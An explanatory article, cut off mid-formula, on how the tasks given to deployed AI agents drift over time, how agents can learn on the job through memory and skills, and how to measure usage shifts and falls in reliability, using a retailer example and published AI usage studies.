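# How the work given to AI agents changes after deployment, and how agents can learn on the job

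## Task mixes, frozen models and learning on the job

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the system receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools or other software, observes what happened, revises its plan, and continues until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check on the agent far less often than it acts. The software around the model, called the harness, holds its instructions, offers it tools, keeps its memory and runs the loop of acting and observing.

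Developers test an agent on a fixed set of tasks, but the work it is given after release can change. A distribution shift is a difference between the tasks or conditions the agent was developed on and those it now meets. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, are usually frozen, meaning they stay as they were at release. Any improvement in the agent's work must then come from something outside the model or from a new round of training.

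Suppose an online retailer releases a customer-service agent in January. The agent can look up an order, edit one that has not shipped, open a return and issue a refund. The rules it should follow would be hard to write down even in January. In the retail case of *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a test environment for building agents, a simulated head of support gives a developer old case transcripts, email archives, website captures and slide decks. The client never wrote down a few of the rules, and the documents disagree on others, such as where a refund should go. Some failures in June that seem to come from changes in the work will therefore come from gaps in the January rules.

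### Four ways the work can change

In January, 60% of the retailer's requests are to track an order, 25% are to change a pending order and 15% are about returns. These shares are the task mix. The retailer then starts selling clothes, which customers often return, and by June the shares are 30%, 25% and 45%. This change in the task mix is called mix shift. If the agent resolves 95% of tracking requests, 80% of order changes and 60% of returns in both months, its overall success rate still falls from 86% to about 76%, because more of the requests are returns.

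Covariate shift is a change in the wording or difficulty of the inputs. In March the retailer opens in a second country, and return requests begin to arrive in two languages, or with three orders in one message. The correct way to handle each return does not change. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives a similar example, in which a business predicts its customers' behaviour from socio-economic factors and the demographics of its customer base change.

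On 1 April the retailer cuts its return window from 60 days to 30 for everything bought from that day on. A customer who writes 45 days after buying is entitled to a refund in March but not in June, even if the two messages are identical. This change in the right answer to the same request is called concept drift. *PolicyBank* (2026) studies it for customer-service agents, which may have to follow a new regulation before anyone redeploys the system. Its test tasks target cases where the written policy differs from the behaviour the company requires, so an agent that follows the document to the letter can still fail.

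In May the retailer's engineers replace the refund tool. Many agents now find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a server lists each tool's name, description and expected inputs. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 123 such servers, each in several versions, with a language model acting as the developer who edits the code between versions. If a tool is renamed, the old call fails and the agent gets an error, so the change is easy to notice. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the call remains valid but a new release runs different code, which may alter where the result goes or what the call modifies. For example, the retailer's refund call might have paid the customer's card in April but issue store credit in May. Agents seem to handle such faults poorly. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment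 in which a researcher injected faults into tools, and agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

A little notation keeps these changes apart. Write $X$ for a request with its circumstances, $k$ for the kind of task it belongs to, and $y$ for the right outcome. The work an agent receives then has the distribution

$$p(X, y) = \sum_k p(k)\, p(X \mid k)\, p(y \mid X).$$

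Mix shift changes $p(k)$, covariate shift changes $p(X \mid k)$, and concept drift changes $p(y \mid X)$. The formula has no term for a tool change. Unlike a classifier, whose work ends with its output, an agent makes calls that depend on software someone else maintains.

Machine learning researchers studied these problems long before language models existed. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes learners that relied only on a window of recent examples, stored their old descriptions of a concept, and reused them when earlier conditions returned. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, 2014) brought together the scattered research.

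The survey's example is a reader of property news who is looking for a flat. A new editor may change the writing style of the articles. A crisis may bring more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes. Or the reader may buy a house and start planning a holiday, so that the relevant articles become irrelevant and the irrelevant ones relevant. Gama and colleagues argue that the old model becomes obsolete only in this last case. That understates the risk for a language-model agent. Their argument concerns where the correct boundary between answers lies, but an agent that handles returns poorly will do worse overall when returns become more common, even if that boundary stays the same. Their observation that concept drift may not show in the inputs does apply well to agents, and it explains why methods for handling drift typically rely on feedback about performance.

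Papers define these terms differently, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, but notes that other authors treat it as one type of "dataset shift". *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses "virtual drift" for changes that leave $p(y \mid X)$ alone, and "label shift" for a change in how often each answer occurs. *CaDrift* (2026) keeps the 2014 division but uses "distributional shift" only for changes in $p(y \mid X)$. The narrow sense of concept drift, a change in $p(y \mid X)$, suits agents better because a rewritten refund policy and a rush of returns need different fixes.

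Changes also differ in timing. The new return window is a sudden change. A change can also be incremental, happening in many small steps, or gradual, with old and new conditions alternating until the new ones take over. Some changes recur, such as the surge of returns every January. A single day of odd requests after a website fault is an outlier, and Gama and colleagues warn against adapting to outliers.

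Widmer and Kubat also described hidden context, which is information that affects the right answer but that the learner cannot see. Mild weather means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa, so the concept will seem unstable to a learner that cannot see the location. The retailer's policy date works the same way. Once the agent can see which policy was in force when the customer bought the item, the information it has again determines the right answer. Much of the concept drift in office work is probably of this kind and can be remedied by showing the agent the missing fact.

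### Why a frozen model starts each task afresh

The model's weights do not change while an agent works. Everything the agent learns about the current task, such as the customer's messages, the order record and the result of each tool call, is held in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. When the task ends, the harness starts a new context for the next customer with the same standing instructions. If the agent took twelve steps one day in February to discover that a bundled return needs one refund per order, it will have to discover this again the next day. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that a deployed agent is in practice as capable on its last day as on its first.

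*Memento-Skills* (2026) gives a formula that shows where there is room for change:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, given $M_t$, its store of past experience at time $t$. On the right side, $\mu$ is the probability that the agent retrieves the stored item $c$, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability that the model chooses $a$ after reading $s$ and $c$. Frozen weights fix $p_{\text{LLM}}$. If the agent also keeps nothing between tasks, $M_t$ is the same at every $t$, and so is the probability of each action in a given situation. Because the model samples its responses, an agent that handles a certain request correctly seven times in ten may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday, but its odds stay at seven in ten. Those odds change only if something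 adds to $M_t$, improves the choice of what to retrieve, or changes another part of the system.

### The layers that can change after release

For the retailer's agent the candidates look like this.

| Layer | What it might hold about returns | How long a change lasts | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The customer's messages, the order record, the policy page the agent has just looked up | Until the task ends | The agent and the harness, at every step |
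| Memory store | A note that purchases made before 1 April keep the 60-day window | Until someone edits or deletes the note | The agent after a task, or a person |
| Skills | A stored procedure for a return that spans several orders | Until someone edits or deletes the procedure | The agent or an engineer |
| Harness | Standing instructions, the refund tool, the amount above which a person must approve | Until the next software change | Engineers |
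| Weights | The general ability to read a complaint and apply a rule to it | Until the next training run | Whoever trains the model |

The boundaries between the table's rows are partly a matter of convention. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts memory and skills as parts of the harness, along with system prompts, rule files and message formats, which it calls protocols. The table lists memory and skills separately because an agent can write to them while it works, whereas an engineer usually has to make changes to the rest of the harness.

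Hou and colleagues also describe a trade-off between storing information in the weights, in external memory and in the context. With each step from the weights towards the context, writing takes less work and people can more easily read what is stored, but recall becomes less dependable and capacity shrinks. The model can use a fact in its weights without looking it up, whereas a note in a memory store helps only if retrieval finds it. Even a context window of a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) can fill up, and the model's attention is spread unevenly over its contents.

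*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that knowledge stored in a model's weights allows fast responses without outside lookups and abilities that generalize across many tasks without special infrastructure. But the weights are a poor place to store the retailer's return window, because to replace one fact there, a developer has to retrain the model, edit its parameters directly or patch its behaviour with further training, and each of these risks side effects on other abilities. A developer can edit a sentence in a policy file in a minute and reverse the change just as quickly.

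So the fix depends on the kind of change. The April policy needs a corrected document, and the new refund tool needs a corrected description. Neither requires learning if somebody at the retailer knows about the change and tells the agent. Learning matters for what nobody thought to write down, such as the twelve-step discovery about bundled returns.

### What counts as learning on the job

On-the-job learning is improvement on later tasks caused by experience of earlier ones during use. Unless stated otherwise, the weights stay frozen throughout. An agent that stores every transcript but handles the next return no better has not learned. IBM, which markets its software framework *ALTK Evolve* under the phrase "on-the-job learning", bases it on this distinction. It says most agents can reread yesterday's transcripts but struggle to extract the principles of a domain from them. The improvement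 must also come from the agent's experience, so a success rate that rises in July because clothing returns have stopped coming in is not evidence of learning.

The basic procedure is older than language models. Gama and colleagues describe a loop in which a system makes a prediction, later receives the true answer, measures its error and updates itself. *Memento-Skills* describes a version for agents, in which the agent observes the task, reads from its store, acts, receives feedback and writes to the store. At the retailer, the agent reads a customer's request for a return, searches its notes and issues a refund. A supervisor then tells it the amount was wrong, and it records a rule for the next such case. Feedback is the weak point because it can arrive late or never, as Gama and colleagues noted. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused may shop elsewhere without complaining.

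Tablan and colleagues built a loop of this kind on a simulated bank's customer service, with 97 tasks that each agent attempted four times. The control agent could search roughly 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts, and its success rate stayed flat. With Mistral Large as the model, it failed all four attempts at 84 of the tasks. A second agent received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and wrote a rule from it. That agent solved 22 of the 84 at least once. The result shows that a frozen model can use earlier corrections. It is weaker evidence about new work, because the agent repeated the same tasks and the corrections were always right, whereas a busy supervisor sometimes makes mistakes.

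On-the-job learning requires that something survives the end of one task and affects the next, so remembering within a single task is not enough. An agent that tries one tool, sees it fail and switches to another is using experience, but this need not leave any record for later tasks, as Shivam points out in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, a news report of September 2026. Hou and colleagues make persistence the dividing line. Extra computation on a single query, such as sampling ten answers and keeping the most common one, may well improve that answer but usually leaves the system unchanged.

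Scheduled retraining also makes lasting changes, and it too may draw on experience from use. A developer could collect the retailer's transcripts every quarter and train a new version of the model on them. This differs from learning on the job in who does the work and how soon the benefit arrives. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) contrasts engineers who curate data and schedule updates with an agent that learns continuously from its own interactions. An agent that writes a note can use it for the next customer, while under the quarterly schedule a lesson from the first week of April has no effect until summer. Each retrained version also needs new evaluation and safety checks, as Tablan and colleagues stress, and carries a risk of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model trains on new material.

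Some cases fall in between. If an engineer reads transcripts of failed tasks and rewrites the agent's instructions, the agent improves from experience, but the engineer did the learning. Many companies will combine human and agent learning, with the agent proposing notes and a person approving them.

An agent that learns quickly can still be misled by what it learned once the rules change. Suppose the retailer's agent correctly noted in March that it should approve returns up to day 60. From 1 April that note is wrong for new purchases, and an agent that trusts it will pay refunds the company no longer owes. A copy of the agent with no memory that reads the current policy page each time would do better.

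## How to tell whether the work has changed

By June the retailer's agent fails more often than it did in January, and its manager wants to know whether customers have started asking for different things. There are too many requests to read them all, but the manager can draw a sample from each month, sort the requests into categories and compare each category's share across months. AI companies do the same with millions of conversations, and their published results show how much the use of AI shifts and where the method goes wrong.

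### From conversations to shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a recurring study of this kind called the Economic Index. The March 2026 edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), compared a sample of conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 with one from November 2025. The February sample contained one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, and another million from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

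A language model sorts the conversations. Anthropic's system matches each one to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Claude also answers set questions about the anonymised transcripts, such as whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal purposes (Anthropic, 2026, January edition, *Economic primitives*). In Microsoft's study, *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) picked one message at random from each conversation in M365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office workers. They showed the classifying model three other messages as context, since a message like "give me 10 more" means little by itself.

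Chance alone will make two samples differ. If the analyst draws $n_1$ requests in one month and $n_2$ in another, and a category has shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

Suppose the retailer samples 400 requests a month and about 15% concern returns. The standard error of the change from one month to the next is then 2.5 percentage points, so a change of less than about five points could easily be chance. With a million conversations in each period, that five-point margin falls to about a tenth of a point. Both figures assume that the requests are independent, which is not quite true because one customer may write ten times. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, accounts for this by resampling whole users when computing its margins.

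For the big providers, then, chance is a minor worry. Misclassification is a larger one. Let $p$ be the true share of returns, $s$ the fraction of returns that the classifier recognises, and $f$ the fraction of other requests that it wrongly labels as returns. The share the analyst sees is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If the true share is 15%, $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 5%, the analyst measures a share of almost 18%. If the retailer then switches to a better classifier with an $f$ of 2%, the measured share drops to about 15%, and returns appear to have become rarer even though the true share hasn't changed. Running the new classifier on the old sample as well would reveal the mistake.

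*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) bases its classifier instructions on earlier work that compared a model's labels with those of human judges. In that earlier work, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.57 for the user's intent and 0.70 for the subject of the conversation. That is good enough to detect large shifts, but a shift of a percentage point or two between neighbouring categories is less reliable.

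The measured change also depends on whether one counts tokens or requests. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. They report that programming rose from roughly 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. But programming prompts on OpenRouter are three to four times as long as general ones. If programming requests are four times as long as others, they account for half the tokens when they make up only a fifth of requests.

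The 11% is also hard to interpret because consistent category labels began only in May 2025, according to the same paper. OpenRouter's classifier reads about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount, and at most the first 1,000 characters of each. When the prompt comes from an agent, those characters may well be the harness's standing instructions, with the task further down. Programming very probably grew on OpenRouter in 2025, but the size of the increase is less certain.

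An analyst can also count people. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured both the share of a company's active users who tried a kind of task in a given week and the share of messages it took up. Industries differed noticeably on the first measure and much less on the second. For the retailer, the natural unit is the request, because the agent succeeds or fails one request at a time.

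### What the comparisons found

On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. Personal use grew from 35% of conversations to 42%, and coursework shrank by the same seven points, from 19% to 12%. If work, coursework and personal use cover all the conversations, work made up about 46% in both months. The fall in the top ten tasks' share came mostly from students and private users, so it is weak evidence about whether people were giving Claude different tasks at work.

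Anthropic found that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, as programmers switched from chatting about code to running agents that write it. Two other kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months: sales outreach (such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails), and monitoring markets and proposing trades.

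However, almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. People were changing how much they used AI for each familiar task, which the previous section called mix shift. This comparison may miss new kinds of work, because O\*NET is a fixed list and a classifier that has to choose from it will give a new kind of request the nearest existing label. A company that designs its own categories should include "other" and read the requests assigned to it. Chatterji and colleagues found that a substantial amount of company use of ChatGPT fell into such a category.

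Earlier editions of the Index are another reason for caution. According to Anthropic's January report, November's 24% was slightly higher than the figure in the previous edition, so concentration rose before it fell. Similarly, eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* (2025) reported that education was becoming more prominent in the September 2025 edition, two editions before coursework dropped. There are too few samples to tell whether these changes are reversals or fluctuations.

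Other services changed too. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, summarised in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, sorted messages by topic. Hicke and Tomlinson followed Microsoft's Bing Copilot and compared it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared their data in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models.

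| Records | Period | Share that rose | Share that fell | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Up to June 2025 | Seeking information, 14% to 24% | Writing, 36% to 24% | United Nations University |
| M365 Copilot Chat | June to September 2025 | Refining text, under 22% to 28.5% | Seeking information, 38% to 33% | Counts and colleagues |
| Bing Copilot | April to September 2024 | Generating text, 6.1% to 11.6%; researching a topic, 12.7% to 19.2% | Looking up a fact, 62.4% to 49.2% | Hicke and Tomlinson |
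| WildChat | March 2023 to August 2024 | Generating text, 22.8% to 55.3% | Looking up a fact, 32.2% to 16.6%; researching a topic, 22.7% to 11.3% | Hicke and Tomlinson |

The studies in the table found conflicting trends. ChatGPT users asked for information more and for writing less over time, while Microsoft's office workers did the reverse. Researching a topic became more common on Bing Copilot and less common in WildChat. The studies use different categories and mostly different years, and the Bing and WildChat records are old, so the table doesn't show which way AI use in general is heading. But the conflicting trends suggest that a company should not use a provider's trend as a forecast for its own agent.

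*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that the split between work and all other use had barely changed since mid-2024, except in Brazil. Personal use was still rising in the other three countries, which is possible if it displaced coursework, since both count as non-work use.

Differences between samples can depend more on who is in them than on when they were taken. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), 61.1% of the Australian conversations in WildChat concern work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global figures. This gap probably has more to do with who uses WildChat than with how much Australians work. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resemble Bing Copilot's most active users more than its ordinary ones, and that later WildChat data contain large numbers of near-identical prompts that appear to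 be generated by software. Similarly, if a retailer tested its agent on requests from its most active customers, the results might not apply to its other customers.

### Cycles that look like trends

For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic switched from seven-day samples to continuous sampling of conversations, which revealed regular daily and weekly cycles. Personal use accounts for around 35% of use on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends on Claude's chat service and Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m.

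The weekend swing is roughly twice the size of the seven-point rise in personal use that the March edition reported. An analyst who compared a Tuesday in November with a Saturday in February would find a large shift caused by the day of the week, not by the three months in between. Anthropic's earlier samples each covered a full week, which avoids this error but does not remove seasonal effects. The March edition attributes part of the drop in coursework to winter break in some countries.

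Tax season is the most dramatic example. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on the average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. The multiple would be smaller against March, because most Americans have filed by May. Still, an accounting firm's agent would have a very different job in the second week of April than in the fourth, and the same change would happen again the next year.

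To separate a cycle from a lasting trend, write the share of some category on day $t$ as

$$s_t = T_t + W_t + Y_t + e_t,$$

where $T_t$ is the trend, $W_t$ repeats every week, $Y_t$ repeats every year and $e_t$ is noise. Averaging over whole weeks removes $W_t$. To remove $Y_t$ as well, compare each day with the one 364 days earlier, which falls on the same weekday and at nearly the same point in the season. What remains is the change in the trend, plus noise.

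Telling a lasting change from a seasonal one takes more than a year of records sorted in the same way, and few AI products have them. Anthropic introduced its division into work, coursework and personal use only in the January 2026 report, so the March edition had no comparable figures from the previous February. Seasonal variation could also explain the shift in M365 Copilot from looking things up to polishing text, which Counts and colleagues read as a sign that use was deepening. Their data cover 114 days from 1 June, through the northern summer and into September, with no previous summer for comparison.

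The retailer can check for a seasonal pattern more easily than most, because it handled returns long before it had an agent. Its old support tickets would show the usual share of returns in January and June. If returns were 15% of tickets every January and 45% every June, the change is seasonal. In the example there was no such pattern, and the retailer had instead started selling clothes.

### What causes the drift

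Once the cycles are out, a change in the mix can come from different people writing in or from the same people asking for different things. Divide the users into groups, and let $w_g$ be a group's share of all requests and $s_g$ the share of that group's requests that concern returns. The overall share of returns is $S = \sum_g w_g s_g$, and its change splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta S = \sum_g \bar{w}_g\,\Delta s_g + \sum_g \bar{s}_g\,\Delta w_g.$$

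The bars stand for averages of the two dates. The first sum measures changes within groups, the second changes in who is asking.

Suppose that in January new customers sent 10% of the retailer's requests, and 60% of their requests were about returns, compared with 10% of established customers' requests. In June new customers sent half of all requests, and returns made up 70% of theirs and 20% of established customers'. The overall share of requests about returns rose from 15% to 45%. Of those 30 percentage points, 20 came from new customers sending a larger share of the requests, and 10 came from both groups asking about returns more often. The manager would want to read the new customers' messages first, since they may also be phrased differently.

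*Adopt ≠ Adapt* is the most careful attempt to make this separation for a real service. Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 1,000 Bing Copilot conversations a day for six months of 2024 to represent the population. They also followed 11,905 individual users through 812,650 conversations, excluding anyone who had appeared in the preceding three months so that most would be newcomers. The population changed a good deal, as the table shows, but individuals barely changed. Their messages became 6 to 10% more complex, while population-level changes were about three times as large as those within users. The trend was driven by the arrival of people who behaved differently from the start.

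OpenAI's study of ChatGPT suggests that new users were not the main cause there. Non-work messages rose from about half the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within groups of people who had signed up at the same time. Work messages grew too, by a factor of 3.4, even though their share fell. These results don't strictly contradict the Bing Copilot finding. A signup group's mix can change without any member using the product for different things, if those who came for work write less and those who came for fun write more. The products also differed, since Bing Copilot was largely a tool for looking things up. A company would need to run the decomposition on its own agent's usage to learn whether new users are the main cause.

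New users matter in some places. OpenAI says in *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* that people over 35 are sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country, and that their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. Anthropic links the rise in personal use on Claude.ai partly to casual users who signed up from about February.

The effect of practice is harder to demonstrate. Among Claude users, those who signed up a year before the February sample devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. More experienced users also tend to make requests that take more education to understand. But these comparisons are between different people at one point in time, and Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been more technical from the start and that people who gave up on Claude are missing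 from the sample. The Bing study followed the same people over time and found that they settled into habits, with each person trying roughly 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task.

New products can move work from one channel to another. Coding moved away from Claude.ai partly because Anthropic offered a separate coding agent, Claude Code. The move also changed the task count, because Claude Code splits one job into many small API calls and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. Counts and colleagues suspect that programming's share of M365 Copilot use is falling for a similar reason, as programmers turn to tools built into their code editors, but they say this needs confirmation. Price changes can also shift the mix of work. On OpenRouter, programming often made up more than 80% of the tokens sent to xAI's models until late November 2025, when some consumer apps began offering one of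 those models free and the share of role-play and academic questions grew. A list of launch dates and price changes would help an analyst distinguish such shifts from changes in what people want.

Finally, people may give a stronger model harder work. Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate how long each request to Codex would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours. In May 2026, 25.6% did. Part of that rise could come from users sending more requests, which gives each of them more chances to send a long one. But if the mix of requests had stayed the same, each user would have had to send about 14 times as many to produce the increase. That much growth seems unlikely, so the requests probably did get harder.

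Better models may not be the cause of this change, because users also gained experience and new people arrived over the same months. Johnston and colleagues mention both better models and practised users. Chatterji and colleagues found that firms had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise at different times, but use began to grow faster at all of them in early 2026. If each firm had been learning at its own pace, use should have accelerated first among the early adopters. The simultaneous jump suggests a common cause, possibly a new model or feature, although this evidence concerns the amount of use rather than the difficulty of the work.

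The retailer's response should depend on why the work changed. If new users phrase requests oddly, the retailer needs new test cases. A seasonal change will pass and later recur. If harder requests arrive because the agent has become good at easy ones, its success rate may fall while it does more useful work than before, and the manager should not treat the decline as a fault.

### Few records of agents inside companies

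Nearly all of this evidence concerns people chatting with an assistant. The M365 series leaves out the Copilot features inside Word and Outlook. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of usage figures running to September 2026, excludes company accounts and Codex. OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical use. An agent that takes a request, calls six tools and issues a refund leaves a very different record from a chat, and the public sources contain few such records.

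The study of ChatGPT Enterprise comes closer because it covers work inside organisations, though most of the use was conversational. Output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had adopted the product by June. OpenAI's task classifier covers messages only from 30 October 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues report each firm's tasks at a single point, six months after adoption, so their figures show what kinds of work companies bring to ChatGPT but not whether that work is changing.

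Johnston and colleagues report what organisations use Codex, an AI agent, for. Software work is the main use, though documents and other written output make up a larger share in sales, marketing and recruiting. But this breakdown covers a single 28-day period, ending on 11 June 2026, so it can't show change over time. The rise in long requests was measured in a different group, a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data.

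*New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's API samples as capturing mostly business use. They are the nearest thing to a repeated measurement of automated work in companies. The ten most common tasks made up 28% of this traffic in August 2025 and 33% in February 2026, so API use became more concentrated, while Claude.ai use, after a slight rise in concentration, became less concentrated. But the samples pool all of Anthropic's API customers. If a large retailer signs up, customer service gains share even if the work of every existing customer's agent stays the same. The pooled figure can also stay flat when one company's returns surge and another's fall.

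None of these studies follows a single company's agent from month to month, so they don't show how fast the work of a typical deployed agent changes. Outsiders can also do little to check them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft classify their own traffic with their own or a partner's models, mostly without letting anyone read the transcripts, and the trends seem to show that the products they sell are becoming more useful. Employees of OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z wrote the OpenRouter study. These are reasons to rely more on the raw shares than on the interpretations that accompany them, but not to dismiss the numbers, several of which are unflattering or dull.

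A company's own logs are better evidence about its agent. They contain every request, the company knows when it launched a product or changed a price, and its staff can check a few hundred labels by hand. But even a complete log of requests can miss changes in the work, because a new return policy or refund tool may not change what customers write. To catch these changes, the manager needs a dated record of every change to policies and tools, and a way to check whether the agent's answers are still right.

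## How to measure what the change costs in reliability

The retailer's manager now has each month's task mix and a dated list of changes to policies and tools. To measure how much the changes reduce the agent's reliability, the manager also needs to know how often the agent succeeds at each kind of task.

### Splitting a fall in success

Let $w_k$ be the share of the work that belongs to task type $k$, and $s_k$ the agent's success rate on that type. Overall success is

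$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k.$$

With primes for the later period, the change in success splits exactly into two sums:

$$S' - S = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,s_k + \sum_k w'_k\,(s'_k - s_k).$$

The first sum, the mix part, is the change that would have occurred if the shares had moved but the agent had done each type of task as well as before. The second sum, the within-task part, adds up the changes in success on each type, weighted by the new shares.

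The retailer's overall success rate fell from 86% to about 76% only because the mix of requests changed; the agent's success rate on each kind of request stayed the same. Most real falls probably come partly from a change in the mix and partly from lower success rates on some kinds of request. Suppose an insurer's agent handles routine claims and claims on a new travel policy.

| Task type | Share before | Share after | Success before | Success after |
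|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Travel claims | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The mix part is $(0.60-0.80)\times 0.90 + (0.40-0.20)\times 0.50 = -0.08$. The within-task part is $0.60\times(0.85-0.90) + 0.40\times 0 = -0.03$. If engineers restored the agent's old performance on routine claims, overall success would rise only from 0.71 to 0.74. To recover the other eight points, they would have to make the agent better at travel claims, which it has always handled badly.

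Researchers use the same split for predictive models. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first measures the effect of changed inputs under the old relation between inputs and outcomes, then the effect of the changed relation on the new inputs. Economists have long split disparities between groups in a similar way, using a method that *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) identifies as the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which comes from two 1973 papers. The order of the steps affects the answer. If the insurer computes the mix part with the new success rates and the within-task part with the old shares, the mix part is 0.07 and the within-task part is 0.04. Both versions are valid, but an analyst who switches between them from month to month will report changes that did not happen.

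The formula fails for a new type of task, because that type has no old success rate. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles a related problem by comparing old and new error rates on a shared distribution of inputs. It separately measures how the error changes between the old inputs and the shared ones, and between the shared ones and the new. An insurer that has just added travel claims could more simply apply the formula to the claim types present in both periods and report travel claims on their own line.

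The within-task part is also easy to misread as a sign that the agent got worse. Suppose routine claims include simple ones, which the agent gets right 95% of the time, and disputed ones, which it gets right 70% of the time. If disputed claims rise from 20% to 40% of routine claims, success on routine claims falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The whole within-task part then comes from a change in the mix of claims, which the category was too broad to show. The within-task part also includes the effects of engineers' changes to the harness, so a frozen harness and a continually updated one may show different falls on identical work.

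Finer categories help until they contain too few tasks. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* proposes searching for the subgroups whose performance fell most, after an expert sets the smallest group size and the smallest fall worth reporting. The insurer can have too few tasks even with two categories. With 200 graded routine claims from each period, the standard error of the fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is 3.3 percentage points, so the five-point fall could be due to chance. About 350 claims from each period would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points.

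### Longer tasks fail more often

The mix part is large only if work moves between types on which the agent's success rate differs a lot. With two types, it equals the share of work that moved times the gap in success rates, which for the insurer is $0.20 \times 0.40$. Anthropic's January 2026 report gives a rough idea of how large these gaps are in real use.

In API traffic from 13 to 20 November 2025, Claude succeeded on around 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% of tasks that would take five hours or more. In a line Anthropic fitted to the data, the success rate falls to 50% at 3.5 hours. Most of the sample came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all of it predates Claude Opus 4.5. If a company's agent had these success rates and the share of five-hour tasks rose from 10% to 40%, with the rest under an hour, overall success would fall from 58.5% to 54%, a modest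 drop for a fairly drastic change in the work.

Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. The API records are also single exchanges, some from the middle of a longer session, so the 45% is not the rate at which an agent completes a five-hour job from start to finish. Anthropic compares its figure of 3.5 hours with METR's 2 hours for the same model. METR measures AI systems on a fixed set of tasks, whereas Anthropic suggests that its users choose tasks they expect Claude to manage. A company that assigns its agent everything in a queue may therefore see a steeper decline. METR's figure for the next model, Opus 4.5, was about 5 hours, so the November 2025 rates were already out of date for that model.

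Requests differ in more than length. On Claude.ai, Claude rated 78% of conversations about managing personal life as successful and 61% of those about software development. If the first kind displaced the second, the success rate would rise even if the model hadn't improved. Anthropic also found, in the March edition, that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses. New customers sent half of the retailer's requests in June, up from a tenth, so the manager should compute success rates separately for new and established customers before blaming the agent.

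### How far the work has moved

Tracking the share of requests in each fixed category can miss changes within a category. An analyst can instead compare two batches of requests directly, such as January's and June's. An embedding model turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The analyst then checks whether January's vectors are distributed differently from June's.

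Energy distance is one way to measure this. Draw $X$ and $X'$ independently from the first batch and $Y$ and $Y'$ independently from the second. The distance $D$ is the square root of

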